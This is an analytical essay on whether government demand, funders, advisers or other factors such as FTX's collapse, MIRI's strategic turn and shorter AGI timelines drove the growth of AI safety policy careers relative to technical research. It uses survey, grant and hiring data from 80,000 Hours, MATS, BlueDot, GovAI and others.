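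80,000 Hours recruited respondents through its newsletter, podcast and website, and through advertisements. Staff also sent personal messages to people their programmes had helped. The sample therefore probably overrepresents satisfied users, and because recruitment was open, there is no meaningful response rate.

By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other position through its job board during 2024, and it thought its placement figures could be too low by up to a factor of three. It broke down placements by employer, which doesn't fully separate technical from policy positions because many employers hire for both.

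About 23% of the board's vacancies in 2024 were in AI, and about 24% of AI postings listed policy skills. If the 142 people's placements followed the same pattern, about eight of them would have taken AI policy jobs. If all 142 took AI jobs, the figure would be about 34, or about 100 after allowing for a threefold undercount. Non-technical AI safety grew by roughly 95 to 134 FTEs a year between 2022 and 2025, depending on how many people the 2022 count missed. So the board could have been a trivial or a very large source of policy recruits.

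However, a placement doesn't necessarily make the field bigger. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and got usable answers from 45 (*Half-year update*, 2026). At those 45, about 21% of the top candidates had applied through the board. Without it, most employers would presumably have hired one of the other top candidates. The board may have affected who got policy jobs more than how many there were.

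### What trainees did next

Surveys of former fellows are more useful for finding diversion, because many of the people in them had already trained in technical safety. In early to mid 2024, MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied:

- 49% were working or interning on alignment or control
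- 29% were doing alignment research independently
- 1.4%, which is one person, worked on making AI more capable

That leaves about 15 people, or a fifth of the respondents. Even if all of them had gone into governance, nearly four times as many would have stayed in technical work. By then, governments had been setting up AI safety institutes for several months, and Open Philanthropy had published its list of people it wanted in governance. If policy was drawing large numbers of trained researchers out of technical safety, one would expect more sign of it here.

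The 85 or so alumni who didn't reply may have been more likely to stop working on alignment. But even if 44% of them had stopped, twice the rate among respondents, about two thirds of all alumni would still have been doing alignment work, so moderate bias in who replied wouldn't change the result much. The survey's categories are a bigger problem, because someone who built evaluations for a government institute could have described the job as alignment work.

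The independent researchers' later careers are the most important to follow, since many of them probably depended on grants. MATS surveyed them before Barnes found that Open Philanthropy's funding for technical work other than evaluations had fallen sharply in 2024. Some may have moved after the survey because they ran out of money.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, and describes its 123 respondents as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, with the most from recent cohorts. A difference between its results and the earlier survey's could easily come from who replied.

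*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes, drawing on over 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Talos. Preliminary results suggest that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. The author judged this by eye, without a formal definition, and counted both technical and policy work as AI safety. The 80% would therefore include a MATS fellow who joined a think tank and a GovAI fellow who became an engineer at METR. Sorting the same profiles by first fellowship and present job would give a direct estimate of how many people moved from technical work to policy and how many moved the other way.

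BlueDot Impact's results are more informative about the field's expansion. It used online profiles and a January 2024 survey to follow up 342 people who had taken an AI safety course in 2022. It estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

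By BlueDot's own account, the course mostly helped people do what they already hoped to do, but sooner or better. Up to 20 of the 342 (6%) look like clear cases of expansion. The true number could be lower, because AI attracted far more attention between 2022 and 2024, and some of the 20 might have become interested without the course. BlueDot didn't compare them with similar people who hadn't taken it. Its totals also combine everyone working on AI safety, so they don't show how many chose policy.

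Surveys of the wider effective altruism movement have the same problem with categories. In one taken after 2020, more than twice as many people were interested in a research career as in government and policy. But "research" includes work on governance, alignment and global health, and many respondents hadn't yet decided on a career. In the 2024 EA Survey, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, but this figure doesn't show which careers it led them to.

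80,000 Hours may already have the material for a better comparison. It received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, so it turned away many people who resembled those it advised. A researcher could compare how many narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants with technical backgrounds were in policy jobs two years later. Both groups would have faced the same job market and government demand, so a large difference would probably be due to the advice.

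## Government demand and other explanations

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments were hiring people to work on AI safety. If government demand was the main reason policy careers grew, they should have grown little before late 2022 and quickly afterwards. They should also have faltered when a government lost interest, as the US government seemed to in 2025.

### What governments did

| Date | Event |
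|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on advanced AI |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the most powerful models report safety tests and tells federal agencies to hire AI specialists |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turns its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute; the US announces an institute of its own |
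| August 2024 | The EU AI Act comes into force |
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in a foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Her government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce. It promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Someone who left a university or think tank to work there could therefore expect the job to last.

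Government funding has continued so far. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The government's June 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. These reviews cover three or four years, so the institute would receive £60–80 million a year.

But much of this was demand for scientists and engineers. The institute tests AI models, does safety research and shares what it learns with other governments, but it has no power to regulate. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, from companies, universities and nonprofit labs, alongside policy and strategy teams recruited partly from Downing Street and the national security services. British hiring therefore explains the growth of AI safety as a whole better than it explains governance's rising share of the field.

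The US institute, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). At $250,000 a year per employee, that pays for 40 people. GovAI, a nonprofit that depends on donors, spent $11.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most US government jobs in AI policy must have been in Congress and the larger agencies, where they are harder to count.

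In Europe, demand for policy staff started earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators added detailed rules for general-purpose models after that release. Companies and regulators then needed people who could work out what the rules meant in practice. GovAI's Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for these models.

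### Policy careers before ChatGPT

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, and its first research agenda came out in 2018, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2026*. Brundage's career guide appeared in 2017, and CSET opened in 2019. Government demand after ChatGPT can't have caused any of these developments.

Earlier government interest might have drawn AI safety talent toward policy careers. The White House published a report on preparing for AI in October 2016, and in August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to advise it on defence and on competition with other countries. The commission came 14 months after Brundage's guide and about two years after GovAI, so it can't have prompted either. It could have encouraged the founding of CSET, whose first director, Jason Matheny, was a commissioner. However, the commission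 was temporary and closed in 2021, so it offered few people a career.

In those years, an official who worried about military drones or Chinese competition had little reason to hire someone whose main concern was losing control of AI. People who went into policy with that concern were mostly betting that governments would want them later. Open Philanthropy made the same bet with its early grants for institutions and training. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 the organization estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

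People who chose policy careers because they expected government demand to grow were still, in a sense, responding to government demand, and dates can't distinguish them from people who chose those careers because an adviser recommended preparing for that growth. Some moved into policy before the boom in government hiring, so the boom wasn't the only cause. But this doesn't show that funders' and advisers' demands for impact were the other cause, especially since the early advice and the largest early grant required so little detail about how the work would reduce risk.

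Government demand fits the later speed-up much better. Three government bodies account for roughly three quarters of the faster growth in non-technical staff around 2023, and by 2024, 80,000 Hours was citing governments' readiness to act as one reason it ranked governance first. However, any comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT will also include the effects of a large bankruptcy.

### FTX's collapse

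The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given AI safety about $32 million between February and August that year, by one estimate. That was nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's combined governance and technical total of $35.3 million in the yearly figures. After the bankruptcy, the fund stopped giving, and some grantees had to return money.

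Anyone who measures governance's share of funding in 2022 has to decide how to count this money. At least $6.6 million of it was technical, because it went to Redwood Research, but most of it is hard to assign. The table adds the $32 million to the yearly figures, which leave out the grants to CSET:

| Treatment of the FTX money | Governance share, 2022 | Governance share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 29% | 43% |
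| All technical | 15% | 43% |
| Half technical, half governance | 39% | 43% |
| Only Redwood's grant technical | 53% | 43% |

Governance's share nearly triples in the year after ChatGPT's release if all the FTX money was for technical work, and falls if almost all of it was for governance. Neither extreme is likely. If the money was split evenly, the share rises by only four percentage points, which is too little to infer much about what governments or funders wanted.

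FTX's collapse probably affected careers as well. Suppose a researcher lost an FTX grant for interpretability in November 2022, looked for work all winter, and joined the British taskforce in the summer of 2023. In a list of careers, this move would look like a response to government demand. But the researcher might have stayed in interpretability if the grant had continued, or left AI safety if the taskforce hadn't been hiring.

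Headcounts are less sensitive to FTX's collapse than grant totals, because people don't usually change jobs within weeks. A better comparison would separate people who had never depended on FTX from those who lost grants. If both groups moved into policy equally often after 2022, the bankruptcy probably mattered little.

### When the US government changed course

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI and froze most federal civilian hiring. If policy careers depended mainly on the US government's interest in AI safety, then applications, grants and hiring should have fallen within a year or so.

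Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. Its research team grew from 11 people to 17, its full-time staff from about 30 to 40, and its spending nearly doubled. It opened its first fellowship in Washington in October 2025, nine months after the repeal.

Some of this growth is less impressive than it looks. GovAI ran three groups of fellows in 2025 and two the year before, so applications per group rose from about 4,850 to 6,000, or 24%, rather than 86%. The number of places grew even faster than applications, from about 36 to 81:

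| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,700 | 18,000 | +86% |
| Groups of fellows | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| Applications per group | 4,850 | 6,000 | +24% |
| Places | about 36 | 81 | +125% |
| Applications per place | about 270 | about 220 | −18% |

The spending figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. GovAI also recruits internationally, and many of its applicants may never have wanted to work for the US government. Still, a 24% rise per group makes a collapse in interest unlikely.

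Grants for policy work also continued. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million over two years for a single AI policy think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Coefficient Giving reports that by 2026 its grantmakers were encouraging some organisations to bring them bigger plans. Growth in that period may have depended more on how much money the funder had to give than on demand from governments.

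Job advertisements are less helpful. 80,000 Hours posted more AI jobs in January 2025 than in any previous month, but employers had presumably planned most of those vacancies before the repeal. The counts of policy skills in its later advertisements combine everything from March 2023 to March 2026, so they might not show a fall after January 2025.

The US institute itself survived. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Its figure for the current budget is $1 million higher than the House letter's. The same request would have cut the budget of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from $1,847 million to $854 million, so the administration evidently gave CAISI a high priority.

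The administration wanted it for different reasons, however. Gates and Szakal listed faster innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI first, though CAISI would also test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse the most advanced Chinese ones. An evaluator hired under Biden could probably do much of this work, but someone who went into policy to draft licensing rules for AI companies would find less to do there.

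So the US government still wanted people who understood AI, and other governments wanted more of them. GovAI expected much of its 2026 risk management work to cover how companies could comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. It also planned to host around 100 fellows that year, including a larger group in Washington. Government demand would fail this test only if policy careers had kept growing while governments in general lost interest, and that hasn't happened.

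The results also count against the idea that demands for impact drove the growth. A funder who wanted a clear path to impact should have become less interested in US federal policy in 2025, when applicants could no longer assume that the White House would welcome safety rules. Open Philanthropy opened its large call for technical proposals in February 2025, but its staff had been planning for months to expand technical grants, and it kept funding policy think tanks.

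### How philanthropy could hide a fall

The Horizon Fellowship pays its fellows, so a senator's office with no budget for an AI specialist can still take one. The number of fellows therefore measures how many offices will accept free help, which may be very different from how many would pay for it.

Suppose the government pays for 100 AI policy staff and foundations pay for another 50 who work in the same offices. The government then cuts its own posts to 70, and foundations, alarmed by this, raise theirs to 100:

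| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by government | 100 | 70 |
| Paid by foundations | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 170 |

A headcount would show growth of 13%, although government demand, measured by what the government was willing to pay for, had fallen by 30%. Foundations would have spent more because the government was spending less. Horizon's larger intake for 2026 could be an example of this, or Horizon may have become better at finding good candidates. The number of offices that hire a fellow with their own money when the fellowship ends would be a better measure of government demand than a headcount.

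Multi-year grants could also delay a fall in staffing. A think tank funded for two years from 2025 doesn't have to cut staff until 2027, even if officials stop reading its reports.

### MIRI and the loss of hope in technical work

Some people may have moved to policy because they stopped believing that technical research would succeed in time. The best evidence is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

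MIRI had been pessimistic for years before it turned to policy in 2023. In 2017 it began a new alignment research programme that relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". A year later its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting research on a smaller scale and explaining its views to others in the field.

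The public reaction to AI had changed by then. MIRI wrote in the strategy update explaining the decision that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that policymakers and the public had been surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI that year. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

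MIRI was already pessimistic in 2021 but did not move into policy then. It apparently also needed a reason to think policy might work, and government interest provided one. This did not require anyone in government to offer MIRI's staff a job.

MIRI compared the likely impact of its options, as funders who demand impact ask applicants to do. But its plan was not easy to win support for. It wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans, or at least to build the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project. MIRI wrote that these efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but chose them because its other plans looked even less promising.

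There is also little sign that a funder pushed MIRI to change direction. At the end of 2024 it had enough reserves for about two years and was unsure who would fund it after that (MIRI, 2024). If it had changed direction to please donors, it would presumably have been surer of their support.

One MIRI staff member wrote a note to the strategy update disagreeing with the decision. This person thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. They expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for major regulation within three years. So someone could share much of MIRI's view of the danger and still prefer research.

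MIRI is also an unusual organisation. It had already changed its main focus around 2003, 2006, 2013 and 2017, and the 2013 change, from building communities to mathematical research, was roughly the reverse of its latest move. Most trained technical researchers don't seem to have followed MIRI's example, judging by how many former MATS fellows were still working on alignment in 2024.

MIRI's announcement may have influenced people who hadn't yet chosen a career. One reader predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". If that happened, people would have turned away from technical research without any funder or adviser asking them for a theory of impact. The reader gave no examples, and other readers welcomed the change.

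### Companies as the home of technical research

AI companies may have taken over enough technical safety work that nonprofits and donors concentrated on policy. The companies have the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them. A researcher who wanted to study such a system had good reason to join one, and a donor might reasonably have decided that the companies could pay for the work.

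Hiring by companies could change what nonprofits do without reducing the total amount of technical safety work. Suppose nonprofits employ 100 technical researchers and 50 governance staff, and companies hire 40 of the researchers. Governance's share of nonprofit jobs rises from 33% to 45%, though nobody has changed fields. Headcounts that miss many of the companies' safety staff would then show a shift toward governance, but part of that shift would come from researchers changing employers.

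Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, doesn't seem to have thought that companies were taking care of technical safety. In 2025 it was expanding its technical grants, not cutting them as that view would imply. That year Berger and Oehlsen also gave "comparatively weak commercial incentives" for companies to invest in safety and security as a reason for philanthropists to get involved.

Company support has also been unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. Someone who saw this might have gone into policy because companies were neglecting technical safety, rather than because companies had taken over that work.

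### Less time to do research

People now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did when the field was small. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2036 felt very bold at the time. They add that by 2025 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for AGI, which isn't quite the same thing, was June 2033. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years, with a mean of 14.6 and one outlier at 52.

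Someone who thinks alignment will take 20 years of research and expects AGI in nine has reason to prefer policy work. A law can pass in a year or two, and if it slows AI development, researchers have longer to finish. MIRI made a version of this argument, saying that its own alignment research might not succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

Short timelines are also a problem for many policy careers. A student who starts a law degree in 2023, joins a congressional office in 2026 and needs ten years to become senior will be too late if AGI arrives in 2033. Karnofsky similarly warned that government work probably takes a long time to have an impact. Short timelines favor work that people can do soon, which might be advising a regulator or running an experiment on an existing model. Coefficient Giving gave short timelines as a reason for its rapid growth in 2026, when it made its largest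 AI safety grant for alignment research.

The release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 made many people expect AGI sooner and made ministers pay attention, so someone who went into policy in 2023 could have been responding to shorter timelines or to government interest. The years before ChatGPT would be more informative. If people whose timelines had shortened by 2021 were already leaving technical research for policy, government demand after ChatGPT couldn't be the reason. MIRI's leaders were deeply pessimistic by then but hadn't moved into policy.

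### Trained on grants, hired by governments

When Britain set up its taskforce in 2023, it needed people who already understood advanced AI. Philanthropists had been paying to train such people for years. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Some former fellows and scholars have gone on to work at the AI Security Institute, and others in the US Senate. Companies had also trained some of the institute's leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

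Without the grants, governments might have hired other people, or the same people with less experience. GovAI chooses one applicant in about 220, and anyone that promising would probably have found some way into policy. Without the government jobs, many of those trained on grants might have stayed at think tanks or left the field. Here is an invented example of how grants and government hiring could work together, counting everyone in policy careers:

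| | Governments don't hire | Governments hire |
|---|---|---|
| No early grants | 50 | 100 |
| Early grants | 100 | 300 |

Early grants alone add 50 people, and government hiring alone adds another 50. Together they add 250. The extra 150 might exist because experienced people got new government programmes running sooner, and those programmes then hired others. All 150 depended on both causes, so they can't meaningfully be divided into a share due to grants and a share due to government hiring.

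If the real numbers were like these, policy careers would double from 50 to 100 while philanthropists were paying for training, then triple to 300 once governments began to hire. Without the grants, only 50 people would have joined in the second stage instead of 200, a loss of three quarters of the growth. Anyone who relied on timing would wrongly credit all of that growth to governments.

Philanthropy may also have created some of the government demand. Open Philanthropy credited its grantees with a modest role in the British summit and Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported critically that Horizon's fellows had at times worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, many of whom support limits on chip exports to China. If a fellow persuades a senator to take AI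 risk seriously and the senator then hires an AI adviser, the new job results from both government demand and the grant that paid for the fellow.

Foundation funding can't account for most of the government demand for advice after 2022. ChatGPT became famous around the world within weeks, and ministers would have wanted advice about it even if no foundation had ever funded a think tank, though they would have had fewer experienced people to ask.
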